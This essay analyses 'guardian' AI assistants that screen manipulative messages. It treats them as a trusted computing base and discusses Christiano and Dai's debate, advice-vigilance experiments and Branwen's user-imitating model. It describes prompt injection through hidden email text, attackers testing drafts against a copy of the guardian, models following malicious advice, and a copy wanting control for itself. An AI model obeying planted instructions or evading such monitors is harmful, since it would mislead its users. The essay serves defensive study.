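# Guardian AI assistants as a trusted computing base for human belief

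## Guardian assistants and the trusted computing base

A guardian assistant is a personal AI that reads what other people, companies and AI systems send to its user, and protects the user from manipulation by screening that content, summarizing it or answering it. Spam filters and automatic email summaries already do parts of this job, but the full idea exists mostly in proposals and research prototypes. Its supporters argue that persuasive text has become easy to write and to tailor to a single reader, so the reader needs an AI of her own. But she then depends on that AI, and if it breaks, an outsider takes it over, or its owner turns it to other uses, the protection fails for everything it reads. Computer security engineers call the parts of a system that its security depends on in this way the trusted computing base (TCB), and they have worked since the 1970s on how to design them.

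### One email and three functions

Suppose an insurance company emails a customer to say that her home policy "ends tonight", that most households on her street have renewed, and that one click will lock in the price. Her guardian assistant reads the email before she does.

The assistant can screen the email by letting it through, moving it down the inbox, or holding it back. It can summarize the email, showing her two lines in its place: the company wants 12% more than last year, and the current contract runs for another nine days. Or it can counter the email by adding what it leaves out: the claim about her street has no source, the midnight deadline is a sales technique, and a competitor charges less.

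These functions go wrong in different ways. A customer whose guardian wrongly holds back an email has no reason to look for it. A bad summary is easier to catch because she can open the original, though she would need a reason to. A bad counter-argument appears next to the text it answers, so she can compare the two. But countering is itself persuasion, by a system that may know her habits and finances better than the insurer does.

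An advisory guardian only comments, so the user still sees the original content. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) presents one for conversations with chatbots. Its interface highlights manipulative wording in a reply and names the tactic and the possible hidden incentive behind it. Forethought, a research organisation, sketches "guardian angels" that run in the background and alert people when they are about to do something they might regret. A filtering guardian decides what the user sees by blocking, reordering, summarizing or rewriting content. Forethought's *Design Sketches* (2026), a rough research note, proposes recommender systems that choose content by what people would endorse in the long run. An advisory guardian can become a filtering one without any change to the software. A summary printed above the full text looks like advice, but after a month of accurate summaries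 the user may stop reading the full text and see only what the summary includes.

### Why people want a guardian

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as changing people's beliefs or behaviour without their full awareness or consent. People are bad at noticing manipulation on their own. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Lertsutthiwong et al., 2026) cites a shopping experiment in which fewer than one in four participants noticed they were being steered toward sponsored products, and explicit "Sponsored" labels did not significantly weaken the steering.

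In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) discuss "epistemic" AI agents, which pursue knowledge-related goals without sustained human input and change the information around them as they do so. They suggest that such an agent could serve as an "epistemic backstop" that flags fallacies and factual errors in political speech and everyday reading as they occur. It could also serve as an "attention guardian" that filters out clickbait and irrelevant advertising, or as an "epistemic leveler" that joins a consultation with a doctor, lawyer or broker, translates the jargon, checks the advice for conflicts of interest and proposes questions to ask.

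Others want guardians for larger reasons. Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption is roughly that people with AI help can gain as much influence as any rival AI, which requires that their judgment stay sound when they encounter that rival. Gwern Branwen's *Guardian Angels* (2026) starts from the claim that nobody has a coherent vision of how people will handle "cognitive security".

But the backstop works only if the agent is "robustly grounded" in factual accuracy and critical reasoning, and Marchal and colleagues list several ways it might not be. Users may lose the habit of reasoning for themselves. An agent that spares its users complex or distressing material may confine them to a silo. Current models also state falsehoods with too much confidence, and attackers can mislead them with planted text. The argument for a guardian therefore depends on much that a buyer would want someone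 to establish first.

There is some evidence on how an advisory guardian affects users. AI Watchdog, which appears in the browser as an animated dog, follows a conversation with a chatbot and warns the user when a separate classifier detects one of five patterns: flattery and excessive agreement, brand bias, pretended human feelings, content added beyond what the user asked for, and harmful advice. Poonsiriwong and colleagues tested it on 150 people, who planned a trip and researched a work presentation with a chatbot scripted to include manipulative turns. Participants without the dog followed 71.7% of the steered recommendations, while those warned at the moment of manipulation followed 53.7%. When the warning also required a written response, the rate was 63.0%, which was not significantly different from having no guardian. Briefing people in advance made no significant difference either.

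The warnings worked, but they did not make people better at spotting manipulation. Across the whole experiment, 80% of participants flagged no manipulative turns, and the groups did not differ significantly in how aware they reported being. People may have grown more careful because the guardian told them to, without seeing for themselves what was wrong. If so, a mistaken warning could sway them just as well, and the same paper cites an evaluation of live monitoring in which faulty monitors drew users away from accurate content. Users therefore still depend on an advisory guardian, but they can disagree with it, and that ability is worth having even if they seldom use it.

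### What a trusted computing base is

Nibaldi (1979), in the MITRE Corporation specification *Trusted Computing Base (TCB)*, defined the TCB as all the access control mechanisms for an operating system. The Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1985), or Orange Book, widened the definition to all the protection mechanisms that together enforce a computer system's security policy, including those in hardware and firmware. The definition is most useful for identifying what can be left out of the TCB. Designers draw the boundary so that the policy holds even if a part outside it is buggy or hostile, as long as every part inside works.

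Rushby (1984), in *A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems*, explains this with an office where untrusted clerks handle classified folders. Clerks of the same security level share a room, folders of the same classification share a vault, and a guard patrols the hallway between them. The guard lets clerks fetch folders only from vaults at or below their own level, and deposit folders only in vaults at or above it. He also makes sure that clerks carry nothing when they enter a lower vault or leave a higher one. Secrets cannot travel downward even if the clerks are careless or corrupt. The TCB includes both the guard and the walls, because a door between the Secret and Unclassified rooms would let clerks bypass him.

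In this vocabulary, a part is trusted if the system's security depends on it, and trustworthy if it deserves that dependence. Nibaldi, for example, uses "trusted subject" for a program that has permission to break some of the rules, such as by lowering a document's classification. Trustworthiness takes evidence. As Rushby puts it, security mechanisms must be correct and must also be seen to be correct. A guardian becomes trusted when its user stops checking its work, but that doesn't make it more trustworthy. *Position* (2026), a paper on AI as an extension of the self, describes how this can lead to a dependency in which users gradually hand over their judgments of credibility to a mechanism whose workings they cannot see.

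Security researchers already place language models inside the TCB. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) observe in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* that the model becomes a central part of the TCB in an AI agent, a system that acts for its user by calling software tools. *AgentKernel* (2026) describes an operating system for agents in which a language-model classifier, the Semantic Firewall, helps decide what content reaches the agent. If the firewall did this for a person instead of an agent, it would be a filtering guardian. The Department of Defense criteria include an older, similar component, the "front-end security filter", which checks incoming data against a stated policy.

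But these works are about protecting files, credentials and actions. None of them draws an analogy to a person's beliefs, so the tests of a guardian below apply the works' standards to a subject they don't cover.

### The three requirements on a reference monitor

A reference monitor is the central checker in a TCB. The idea goes back to a 1972 report by James P. Anderson's firm for the US Air Force, and the Department of Defense criteria repeat the report's three requirements. The mechanism must always be invoked, it must be tamper-proof, and it must be small enough that evaluators can be sure their analysis and tests are complete.

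A guardian is not always invoked. It can read email and perhaps a social media feed, but it doesn't check what an insurance agent says at the door or what a colleague repeats at lunch from a persuasive chatbot. The colleague connects two of Rushby's rooms by carrying content from an unprotected channel to a protected person, and he adds his own credibility to it. Researchers have tried to close some of these gaps. Poonsiriwong and colleagues mention a wearable device that judges whether spoken arguments have evidence behind them, and another that delivers live fact-checks through discreet taps. Closing the gaps this way requires a machine that listens to every conversation, and the guardian's errors then affect each channel it gains. Partial coverage is a weakness by the standards of 1972, but it leaves the user some information that the guardian has not filtered or altered.

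Being tamper-proof is harder, because a guardian assistant has to read what it judges. Rushby's guard only compares the level of a clerk with the level of a vault, and never opens a folder. A guardian has to read the whole email to judge whether it is manipulative, and the email's author may be the very person it should protect against. This exposes it to prompt injection, in which someone places text in content so that an AI reading it will treat the text as an instruction. The insurer might add a line in white letters at the bottom of its email, instructing any AI reader to mark the offer as the best available. The guardian may then become a confused deputy, a program that an outsider tricks into misusing its legitimate privileges. The insurer has no access to the inbox, but its text would direct how the guardian uses its own access.

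Christodorescu and colleagues, who describe 11 real attacks on AI agents, explain why filtering out all such instructions would not solve the problem. Agents often should change what they are doing because of something they read. For example, an agent summarizing a software problem should look at a second problem if a note says the first depends on it. Useful and malicious instructions differ in where the text came from and how much it changes what the agent does, and agents have trouble determining either.

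The user also needs a way to tell the guardian's messages from imitations. The Department of Defense criteria define a "trusted path", a way for a person to communicate directly with the TCB that other software cannot imitate. A guardian whose comments look like the text around them has no such path unless its designers build one. Without one, the insurer could print "Your assistant has verified this offer" at the top of the email.

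The usual example of a small trusted computing base is seL4, an operating-system kernel that Gerwin Klein and colleagues proved in 2009 to match its formal specification. Engineers can read such a kernel line by line, but reading the billions of numerical weights in a large language model doesn't tell them how it will handle a new email. Christodorescu and colleagues add that the same prompt can produce different outputs, that nobody can prove a model will always enforce a rule, and that attackers can search systematically for harmless-looking inputs that defeat it. They call building provable defenses on such a base challenging, "perhaps impossible". They imagine a monitor that refuses correctly 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of success, a sender who tried 100 wordings would get at least one through with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. A sender who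 learned from failures would do better.

This standard may be too strict for beliefs. A leaked secret can't be made secret again, but someone who reads a manipulative email can still think it over, ask a friend, or change her mind next week, so a filter that stops most such emails helps her. Such a filter works against scattered, ordinary persuasion, but less well against a sender who has found the wording that gets through and can send it to everyone who uses the same model.

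Another response is to take the model out of the TCB. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) proposes a design called Trinity in which the trusted parts are conventional programs: a parser, a policy engine, an information-flow checker, tool adapters, and a log. Even if an attacker takes over the language model completely, these programs still block any privileged action that breaks the policy. *AgentKernel*, which keeps language-model classifiers inside its TCB, concedes that this TCB is large and has not been minimized, and lists reducing its reliance on those classifiers as a priority.

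A guardian can use part of this approach. Ordinary code can stop it from deleting or forwarding mail, whatever instructions an email contains. But a guardian's dangerous output is often a sentence that its user believes, such as "this offer is fair". A gate that blocks actions would need another language model to decide which sentences to block.

### What a guardian's TCB contains

*SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, counts four groups of components in an agent's TCB: the model weights and system prompt, the layer that runs tools, the storage for secrets and credentials, and the document stores the agent searches. A personal guardian needs a somewhat different list because it serves one person for years and is usually run by a company. The first two entries below come from the survey, and the rest extend it.

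- The weights determine what the model recognizes as manipulation at all. A bias in training tilts every verdict, and no single verdict reveals it.
- The instructions tell the model what to flag and what to leave alone. One added sentence could exempt an advertiser.
- The memory holds what the guardian has learned about its user. A false entry, say that she trusts a certain broker, shapes later advice long after the email that planted it has gone.
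- The update channel can replace any of the above overnight, for all users at once.
- The provider writes the instructions, trains or buys the model, and answers to shareholders and governments.
- The device displays the result, and malware on it can alter a correct warning on its way to the screen.

Under the Department of Defense definition, a TCB's enforcement depends on its own mechanisms and on correct settings from administrators. The user of a personal guardian is both its administrator and the person it protects, so someone who has partly persuaded her can ask her to switch it off.

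### The missing policy

All of this assumes that the TCB has a definite policy to enforce. Nibaldi calls support for a well-defined protection policy the "primary requirement" on a TCB, and the Department of Defense criteria list an explicit policy first among their six basic requirements. The standard example is Bell and LaPadula's model from the 1970s. Let L(s) be the clearance of a program s and L(o) the classification of a file o. Then s may read o only if L(s) ≥ L(o), and may write to o only if L(s) ≤ L(o). A machine can look up both values. Under these and the model's other rules, a system that starts in a secure state provably remains in one after any sequence of permitted steps.

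Nobody has written the equivalent for "free of manipulation". A first attempt might be that a message may reach a user only if it does not manipulate her. But a guardian cannot rely on a label to check this, because the sender of a manipulative message will not attach one. The guardian cannot decide from the text alone either. If manipulation bypasses a person's awareness or consent, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines it, the same email can manipulate a worried pensioner but only amuse a broker.

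People also disagree about what they want protected. Marchal and colleagues point out that one person can want both a quick answer and a deep understanding, and that societies have no single set of goals for knowledge. Some people would allow all speech, while others would stop speech they consider harmful. Their example is a user who sincerely wants to explore the theory that the Earth is flat. Giving her the theory's best arguments would respect her curiosity but might promote a falsehood, while withholding them would mean the guardian decides what she may consider.

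Policies for AI agents are also hard to write, since each request is new. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a request to comment on a numbered software issue. The policy has to let the agent open that issue and write in its comment box, and forbid everything else. A machine may infer the wrong policy, but a right one exists and a programmer would recognize it. With the insurance email, by contrast, two careful people could disagree about whether "most households on your street have renewed" is manipulation or useful information, even if both knew it was true.

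The prototypes fill the gap with different lists of tactics. AI Watchdog checks for five patterns, and *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* checks for three types of pressure. A list is an advance because it gives testers something to test against, though human coders agreed only imperfectly with the script even when Poonsiriwong and colleagues had scripted the manipulation themselves. Without a written policy, no one can prove a guardian correct, however small it becomes, because there is no statement to prove. Its judgments about a particular email then come from the model's training and the provider's instructions. Nibaldi wanted policy and mechanism kept separate so that engineers could change one without rebuilding and rechecking the other, but in a language model both are largely contained in the same weights.

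Some narrower rules can be written today if they govern the guardian's conduct rather than the meaning of the email. They would require the guardian to keep every original within one click, never hold back mail from people in the user's address book, list whatever it does hold back, and leave quotations unaltered. Ordinary code can enforce these rules and an outsider could audit them, but the customer couldn't use them to determine whether her insurer's deadline is real.

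## The exchange between Paul Christiano and Wei Dai on AI message filters

A guardian might not need a written definition of manipulation if it could predict how a message will affect its user. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described such a guardian in a 2021 online discussion with Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI and philosophy. Dai doubted it could work on the conversations he cared about most. The disagreement grew out of an argument about power that Christiano had published two years earlier.

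### The strategy-stealing assumption

Christiano makes that argument in *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019). He supposes that an unaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from people's, controls 1% of the world's resources while people control 99%. Jessica Taylor had argued that people can then expect to decide what happens to 99% of the future. Her argument divides people into 99 groups, each with as many resources as the AI. If every group gains influence as effectively as the AI does, then by symmetry each ends up with as much influence as the AI, and people together keep their 99%.

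This argument depends on the strategy-stealing assumption, which is that for any strategy the AI could use to shape the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources has an analogous strategy that wins them about as much flexible influence. Influence is flexible if its holders can later use it for whatever they decide they want. "Stealing" here means copying. For example, if the AI would gain by building solar farms, the people's own AI systems can build them too.

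Persuasion is hard to copy in this way. If an unaligned AI talks people into handing over what they own, they can't win it back by trying the same arguments on the AI. Suppose the AI starts with 1% of all resources and persuades people to hand over a tenth of the other 99%. Its share rises to 10.9% and the people's share falls to 89.1%, even though their solar farms worked as well as the AI's. In the comments under his post, Christiano said he was particularly concerned about people giving their resources to an unaligned AI because it seemed like a good idea at the time.

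Dai raised a related problem there. An AI that respects its user's mistakes will do worse than one that understands and pursues her real goals, and unaligned AIs could exploit those mistakes. The assumption therefore requires that someone protect people's judgment, both while they hold their resources and later, when they decide how to use them. Dai also thought "assumption" was a misleading word for something people would have to work to make true. Christiano had meant it as a premise for other arguments, but he agreed that the research goal needed a better name. A guardian assistant would be part of the work of making the assumption true.

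### Messages that machines read first

In 2021 Christiano posted a short story about a future in which AI systems run factories, finance and defence, and people judge them by measurable results. Some of the AIs are watchdogs, trained to tell people what to fear. The watchdogs can always produce something frightening, so people can no longer tell real warnings from bogus ones and stop reacting to either. Nobody in the story goes mad from AI-written propaganda, and Dai asked why. The only defence he could think of was for people to retreat into a bubble of trusted humans and AIs and block everyone else.

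Christiano said he had no short answer, and described a set of habits and institutions. He would ignore random messages from strangers, because there would be far too many of them. Attackers usually couldn't force him to see information, just as people today mostly live in places where someone monitors dangerous objects and is responsible for the damage they do. Automated systems would read most messages before he looked at them and tell him what effect each was intended to have. He could then decide whether to read it and how to respond. For the insurance email, the report might read, "This is meant to make you renew tonight without comparing prices."

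Filtering was the smaller part of what he had in mind. People who wanted his attention would normally have to put down a deposit or accept legal liability for harm, which he defined as anything he would judge harmful on reflection. This would let the guardian make attacks unprofitable even if it missed most of them. Suppose a manipulative email earns its sender $2 on average, and the recipient's guardian later proves the manipulation in one case out of twenty. If the sender forfeits the deposit in those cases, any deposit above $40 makes such emails lose money on average.

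This could work well against people who manipulate for money, but a political or religious movement may value a convert far more than any deposit it would have to risk. The remedy also depends on the victim realizing that she is one, and someone thoroughly converted by a message will probably say that it did her good. An arbitrator would have to work out what she would have thought without the message. Deposits also burden honest senders, since few strangers would risk $40 to tell someone an unwelcome truth.

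Christiano expected the quality of protection to vary between people, as computer security does now. Those easiest to manipulate would "drop out" of influencing the future for a while, but he expected many to return, for instance through states that still cared about their welfare. Under the 2019 argument, even dropping out temporarily is a real loss, because whoever takes over their share of influence in the meantime may not give it back.

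### The parity argument

Christiano's central claim is that recognizing a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as producing one. A manipulator picks a message because it predicts that the message will probably lead the reader to act for a reason he would not endorse. A defender with the same skill can make the same prediction, and so has reason to warn the reader. The claim is most plausible when the attacker generates many messages and sends the one it expects to work best, since an equally capable defender would have the same expectation. The guardian can judge a message by its likely effect on the reader, without determining whether the sender is sincere.

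He added what he called a big caveat, that the defender occupies "the position of the interior" and must hold off attackers from every side, each of whom can choose where to strike. He thought that deposits and other structural advantages partly made up for this. But an attacker can also use an hour of computing time on one email, while an equally skilled guardian may have hundreds to read that day. An attacker who can run a copy of the guardian can test drafts on it and discard any that it catches.

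Christiano distinguished three quantities to show how a guardian could keep an attacker from steering it by manipulating its user. X is the judgment the user would reach after some ideal deliberation. X′ is the judgment she actually reaches. X″ is her AI's best guess about X, and the AI acts on X″. The attacker sends a message M to distort X′, hoping that this will also distort X″.

Suppose X is the share of her savings that a woman would give to a new religious movement if she had a year to think it over in good company. Her AI estimates X at 5%. A recruiter sends her a letter, and both he and the AI know that people like her say 25% after reading it, whatever they would have concluded on reflection. She reads the letter and says 25%. The AI expected that answer whatever the value of X, so it learns nothing about X, and X″ stays at 5%.

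If the AI knows everything the attacker knows, the attacker can't predict which way X″ will move. If he could, so could the AI, and it would already have changed its estimate. If reading M shifts X′ in a direction the attacker can predict, the AI also knows that X′ has become a worse guide to X.

But this result protects only the AI's estimate, and the woman remains as persuaded as before. If she now orders the transfer, her AI must either follow an instruction it attributes to manipulation or refuse on the ground that it understands her better than she understands herself. Christiano listed a version of this problem among the complications, noting that an AI that defers to its user does more than treat her judgments as evidence. His other two complications were that nobody has defined the ideal process, and that other people's behaviour is also evidence about X, which attackers may understand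 better than the defender does. An advisory guardian would partly avoid the problem if it told the woman, before she opened the letter, how the letter affects its readers.

### Five drafts of every remark

It's harder to protect someone in a conversation when an honest person could have made each remark. Christiano offered a simple model of such an attack. The attacker samples a few things a human might plausibly say and sends whichever one moves the listener furthest toward the attacker's conclusion, so the dishonesty is entirely in the selection.

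Suppose that an honest remark shifts the listener's view by a random amount with a standard normal distribution, so that it has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Honest remarks then push away from the conclusion as often as they push toward it. The attacker drafts five remarks each time and sends the most persuasive. The largest of five such draws averages about 1.16, so after n messages the listener has moved by about 1.16n. In an honest conversation the total would have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of √n. A guardian that can measure the shifts would therefore see, on average,

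z = 1.16n / √n = 1.16√n

where z counts how many standard deviations the conversation has drifted from what honest talk would produce.

| Messages | Average total shift | z | Honest conversations that drift at least as far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.2 | 12 in 100 |
| 4 | 4.7 | 2.3 | 1 in 100 |
| 9 | 10.5 | 3.5 | 1 in 4,000 |

This matches what Christiano expected. At first the defender can't tell whether a persuasive remark is chance or manipulation, but after a few more remarks it notices that the errors keep pushing in the same direction.

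A patient attacker does better than the table suggests. If he drafts only two remarks each time, the better one shifts the listener by 0.56 on average, and his z reaches 2.3 only after 17 messages. By then the listener has moved 9.6 units, about twice as far as the greedier attacker moved her at the same z. Dai's hypothetical attacker told his AI to take "a very long period of time" if necessary.

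A cautious guardian also accuses honest speakers. One that raises the alarm at a z of 2.3 after four messages will flag 1% of them and catch about half of the attackers who choose from five drafts. If one conversation in a thousand is an attack, it accuses roughly 20 honest people for every attacker it catches. Waiting for nine messages and a z of 3.5 nearly removes the false alarms, but by then the listener's beliefs have shifted more than twice as far.

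These figures assume that the guardian knows the honest baseline. If the conclusion is true and the speaker has good reasons for it, honest remarks will also push the listener toward it. A knowledgeable friend whose remarks shift the listener by 1.16 on average produces the same z as the attacker. The guardian could tell the two apart by their unsent drafts, since the attacker has four for each message sent and the friend has none, but it never sees those drafts.

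Christiano himself pointed out that a defender that matches the attacker can tell which of two remarks is more persuasive, but can't tell whether a drift toward the conclusion is surprising or is where good reasoning leads. He thought this difficulty arises only when the right answer depends on something that other people know and the user and her AI don't, or when the AI ought to defer to a process that includes other people. But not knowing something is one of the main reasons people talk to each other, so the difficulty arises in many conversations.

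### Dai's objections

A guardian could try to reconstruct the missing drafts by modelling what the speaker would honestly say. Dai had already suggested such a model as his best guess at how a filter might work. Christiano's AI would keep a probability distribution over the things that an uncompromised Wei Dai might say. It would treat a statement on the fringes of that distribution as evidence that an attacker had compromised him and was working through him.

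Dai then described living with this filter. He would sometimes change his mind, occasionally in ways the model hadn't predicted. When he wanted to tell Christiano about it, his own AI would warn him that the remark would make Christiano's AI more suspicious of him and raise his risk of being blocked, and would ask whether he still wanted to say it. If this happened to everyone, moral and philosophical progress would depend more on the filters' predictions than on what people thought. The filters could have this effect without blocking any messages, because people would learn not to say things that might get them blocked.

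Christiano replied that he would rather look directly at the effects of what someone says than model the speaker and guess whether the speaker is malicious. But he conceded that for the conversations Dai had in mind, his own proposal would look a lot like Dai's. The example with five drafts shows why, since only a model of the speaker can distinguish honest remarks from selected ones when both have the same effect on the listener.

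Dai also worried that early mistakes would become permanent. If the first models of honest speech are poor, people have to work together to improve them. But an attacker would also propose changes, so it would be risky for anyone's filter to accept other people's fixes. Software companies deal with a similar problem by cryptographically signing their updates. A signature on an argument would prove who sent it, but not whether somebody had manipulated the sender first.

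Dai was most concerned about an attack that imitates an ordinary conversation about philosophy or about what one ought to do, but that an AI has optimized to lead the listener to a chosen conclusion. One step might contain a philosophical error that neither the listener nor her guardian could find. To be sure of finding it, they would need to know which kinds of reasoning reliably lead to true answers in philosophy, which nobody knows. Dai asked Christiano for an example of a sentence the guardian might show her in such a case.

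Christiano proposed remedies for other kinds of attack. The guardian should explain the error if a message would lead the user to a false belief, and help her carry out her preferred policy on threats if the message contains one. His answer to the philosophical conversation was the argument about drift. A guardian built on that argument might warn the user that a person's last nine remarks have moved her toward his view more than chance would explain, but the same warning could apply to an excellent teacher.

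Christiano's main answer was that people should postpone such conversations. He had been thinking of people who are attacked while going about their ordinary business. His story takes place over a short time, and he hoped that people would leave moral deliberation until after the period of rapid technological change. In the meantime, they could tell their AIs not to treat untrusted messages as evidence about what is good. He worried that communities might find it hard to recover their trust in one another afterwards. He worried more that people might keep arguing on the internet anyway and instruct their AIs not to protect them from the results. A guardian can do little about this, because the user who gives that instruction is also the guardian's administrator.

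Some of the failures that Dai feared would come from the protection itself. People might be swayed by AI advisers that are extremely convincing but bad at philosophy. Or they might ask their AIs to guard them against changes in their values, without being able to tell corruption from progress. In both cases the guardian does what its user asked, and the failure requires no outside attack.

Christiano thought the problem "may be too hard for civilization to cope with", although it didn't seem particularly hard to him in principle. He compared it to cybersecurity.

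### What language models do with bad advice

Experiments can test parts of the parity claim. In *Under the Influence*, Robinson, Collins and colleagues (2026) tested whether six language models could use good advice and reject bad advice during a task. The models had to find a safe download link among dangerous websites, choose among online sale listings that included scams, or decide which of four code changes to merge when some were unsafe. GPT-5 wrote the advice, sometimes to help and sometimes to mislead.

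Without advice, the models succeeded 71% of the time. Good advice raised this to 91%, and malicious advice cut it to 31%. Claude Opus 4.8 found a safe link in 75% of the web tasks by itself and in none with a malicious adviser. GPT-5, which gave the malicious advice, is older than several of the models it misled, so it had no obvious advantage in skill.

Yet the models could recognize the harm when asked about it. Robinson and colleagues had each model rate, from −1 to +1, the situation the advised action would lead to. The average was −0.47 for malicious advice and +0.54 for good advice, and the difference was significant for every model and every task. The models had the ability that Christiano's argument requires, but they didn't apply it while acting. The researchers suspect that training on human approval has made models naively trust whoever is talking to them. If so, a capable model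 won't necessarily be a vigilant guardian, and its designers will have to add the check as a separate step.

Robinson and colleagues built such a step, which they call a vigilance harness. One query has the model extract the action that the adviser recommends. A second, without the advice, has it rate where that action leads. A third, also without the advice, has it choose its own action. The harness keeps a running level of trust in the adviser between 0 and 1. When the two actions differ, it follows the adviser only if trust exceeds the model's own estimated success rate at the task. Under malicious advice, the harness raised success from 31% to 67%, while a plain warning in the prompt that the advice might be manipulative raised it by only 18 percentage points. When the advice was good, both lowered success, from 91% to 74% with the harness and to about 76% with the warning.

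Much of the harness's protection seems to come from the model's tendency to ignore advice. Trust in the adviser starts at 0.5, and under the paper's settings a first rating of v moves it to 0.5 + v|v|/4. An average malicious suggestion lowers trust to 0.44, and an average good one raises it to 0.57. A model with self-confidence of 0.7 ignores the adviser in both cases. When the researchers set self-confidence to 0.2, success under malicious advice fell to 1%, because even the worst possible first rating leaves trust at 0.25, which is still above the model's self-confidence. At 0.5, the sign of the first rating determines whether the model follows the adviser or itself, so this setting comes closest to testing detection alone. Success was then 53% with malicious advice and 76% with good advice.

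A human user would face the same trade-off. Someone who knows a subject well loses little if her guardian tells her to stick to her own opinion, but a beginner needs advice from others, so her guardian has to judge correctly which advice is bad.

GPT-5 wrote all the advice, so the experiment doesn't show how detection changes as the persuader improves. Other researchers have directly tested a weaker guardian against a stronger persuader. Robinson and colleagues also have some evidence on harm that is harder to see. It comes from Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them back, so a push that looks harmless can ruin the puzzle many moves later. The models still rated malicious suggestions below good ones in Sokoban, but less harshly than in the other tasks, and the plain warning protected them better than the harness did.

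These results support Christiano's position when a message recommends something specific, such as a link, a car or a piece of code, and the guardian can judge the outcome without reading the sales pitch. He initially had these attacks on ordinary business in mind. In Dai's conversation about ethics, a remark may recommend no action, so the harness's first query would have nothing to extract.

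## Gwern Branwen's proposal for a model that imitates its user

Christiano's guardian predicts how a message will affect its user. Gwern Branwen, an essayist who writes about AI under a pseudonym, wants to train a model to imitate its user instead. He traces his worry to when he tried to phone his great-aunt and found her voicemail full every time. Her daughter told him this was deliberate, because there were so many phone scams that his great-aunt no longer trusted herself to answer and had her daughter screen everything. In *Guardian Angels*, Branwen asks why he should expect to cope any better in a few years, when he already struggles to recognize simple AI-written text.

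Branwen proposes a language model trained on one person's data until it emulates her personality, values and preferences. It would screen her messages for attacks, including false stories backed by networks of fake media. It would also direct the other AI agents that do her work, because he hopes to make people a hundred times more productive as well as safer. Directing agents makes the model's mistakes more serious, because it can then act on a mistake before she hears about it, as well as mislead her.

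### Training on one person

Branwen thinks today's chatbots make poor guardians partly because their weights are frozen. If a user spends an hour correcting one, it loses most of the corrections when the session ends. A chatbot must also serve anyone, for any purpose, so it has no basis for judging whether a request is out of character.

He would replace the frozen weights with continual training, using an older technique called dynamic evaluation. A language model works by predicting the next token, which is a word or part of a word. In dynamic evaluation, the software compares each prediction with the token that actually came next, and adjusts the weights to make that token more likely:

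w_new = w_old + η ∇ log p(next token | text so far)

Here w stands for the weights, η is a small step size, and ∇ gives the direction of change that raises the probability fastest. After training on enough of one woman's emails and chats, a general text model becomes good at predicting her writing. The software mixes in some general text, perhaps 5%, so that the model can still follow instructions and write code. Each adjustment takes about twice as much computation as the prediction, so Branwen estimates that running such a model needs at least three times as much computation as running a frozen one.

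Old emails leave gaps, because people seldom write down what they would do in unusual situations, so the guardian asks the user questions. It runs several slightly different copies of the model and looks for cases where their predictions differ. If two copies predict that the user would accept an insurer's offer and a third predicts that she would refuse, the guardian asks her and trains on the answer. Branwen estimates that three copies need more than six times as much computation as a frozen model, although his own rule of thumb gives nine times. He wants the guardian to ask many questions at first and eventually only a few hard ones a day, but he considers a guardian that never asks untrustworthy.

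He bases his optimism about this on DAgger, a 2010 method for learning from an expert's corrections. DAgger guarantees a limit on how far the learner falls short of the best imitator it could have become. The guarantee assumes that the expert's answers are correct, but here the expert is the user, whom others are trying to manipulate.

The software records everything in an append-only log, adding new entries but never changing old ones. The log holds the user's statements, her commands and their results, the questions and answers, and the documents the guardian has taken in. When a better model comes out, the software can train it on the whole log.

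In the summer of 2026 Branwen was exploring a prototype model that would imitate him. He planned to start with an off-the-shelf model of under 100 billion parameters and train it on about a gigabyte of his own text, including more than a million chat messages. A later version of *Guardian Angels* adds that he has founded a startup, Guardian Angel Intelligence. The tests he lists would check whether the prototype can turn a one-sentence idea into an essay he would publish and whether it answers readers' questions as he would, but none includes an attacker.

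Outsiders would find it hard to check such a guardian, since Branwen considers its user the only competent judge. *Screencasts could be scalable data + evals for single-user emulation*, a response to his essay, proposes a test for people who have written little. The tester withholds from the model a recording of the user browsing ten tweets, then checks whether the model can predict her choices. But a model could pass by correctly predicting that she will fall for bait in the tweets.

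### Two claims about security

Branwen's first security claim, labeled as speculation, is that a model trained to be one particular person would resist prompt injection. An ordinary assistant may follow an instruction to email its user's passwords to a Russian address, because some user might want that. A model of a woman with no Russian contacts would respond as she would to an absurd request. It would treat the email containing the request as something to read and perhaps ignore, so it could not become a confused deputy.

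The claim is plausible for crude commands, since a model that imitates the customer is unlikely to obey a hidden line in the insurer's email. But people fall for well-written phishing emails, and a model that reads email the way its user does may fall for the same ones. The attacker would then have to persuade the guardian instead of commanding it, but the customer wanted the guardian to protect her from persuasion.

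Branwen's second claim is that imitation "weakly" solves the principal-agent problem, which arises because someone who acts on another person's behalf has interests of her own. He says it does this by making the agent as much like the principal as possible. If the model captures a user's values and personality, he writes, she can trust it as much as she trusts herself.

His great-aunt, by contrast, had stopped trusting herself on the phone, and her daughter could help because the daughter's judgment differed from hers. In Christiano's notation, a guardian should estimate X, the judgment its user would reach after ideal deliberation, but imitation trains it on X′, the judgment the user actually reaches. Christiano's AI keeps its 5% estimate of what the woman would give the recruiter's movement, but Branwen's guardian may ask her, get an answer of 25%, and train on that.

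Branwen would answer that the guardian should produce what its user would, "but with higher quality", since it can spend far more time on each question. Critics in the online discussion of the essay thought this phrase hid most of the alignment problem, because the hardest part is making a copy of a person smarter without changing what it wants.

They also doubted that a copy would be an ally. If a woman writes "I want to control my money", a faithful copy of her might learn to want control for itself. One reader of *Guardian Angels* joked that his twin might decide he was an inefficient version of itself who used too many of its tokens. A developer could instead train the model to want the user to have control, but then its preferences would differ from hers, and imitation alone would no longer guarantee that the two agree.

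### Objections and replies

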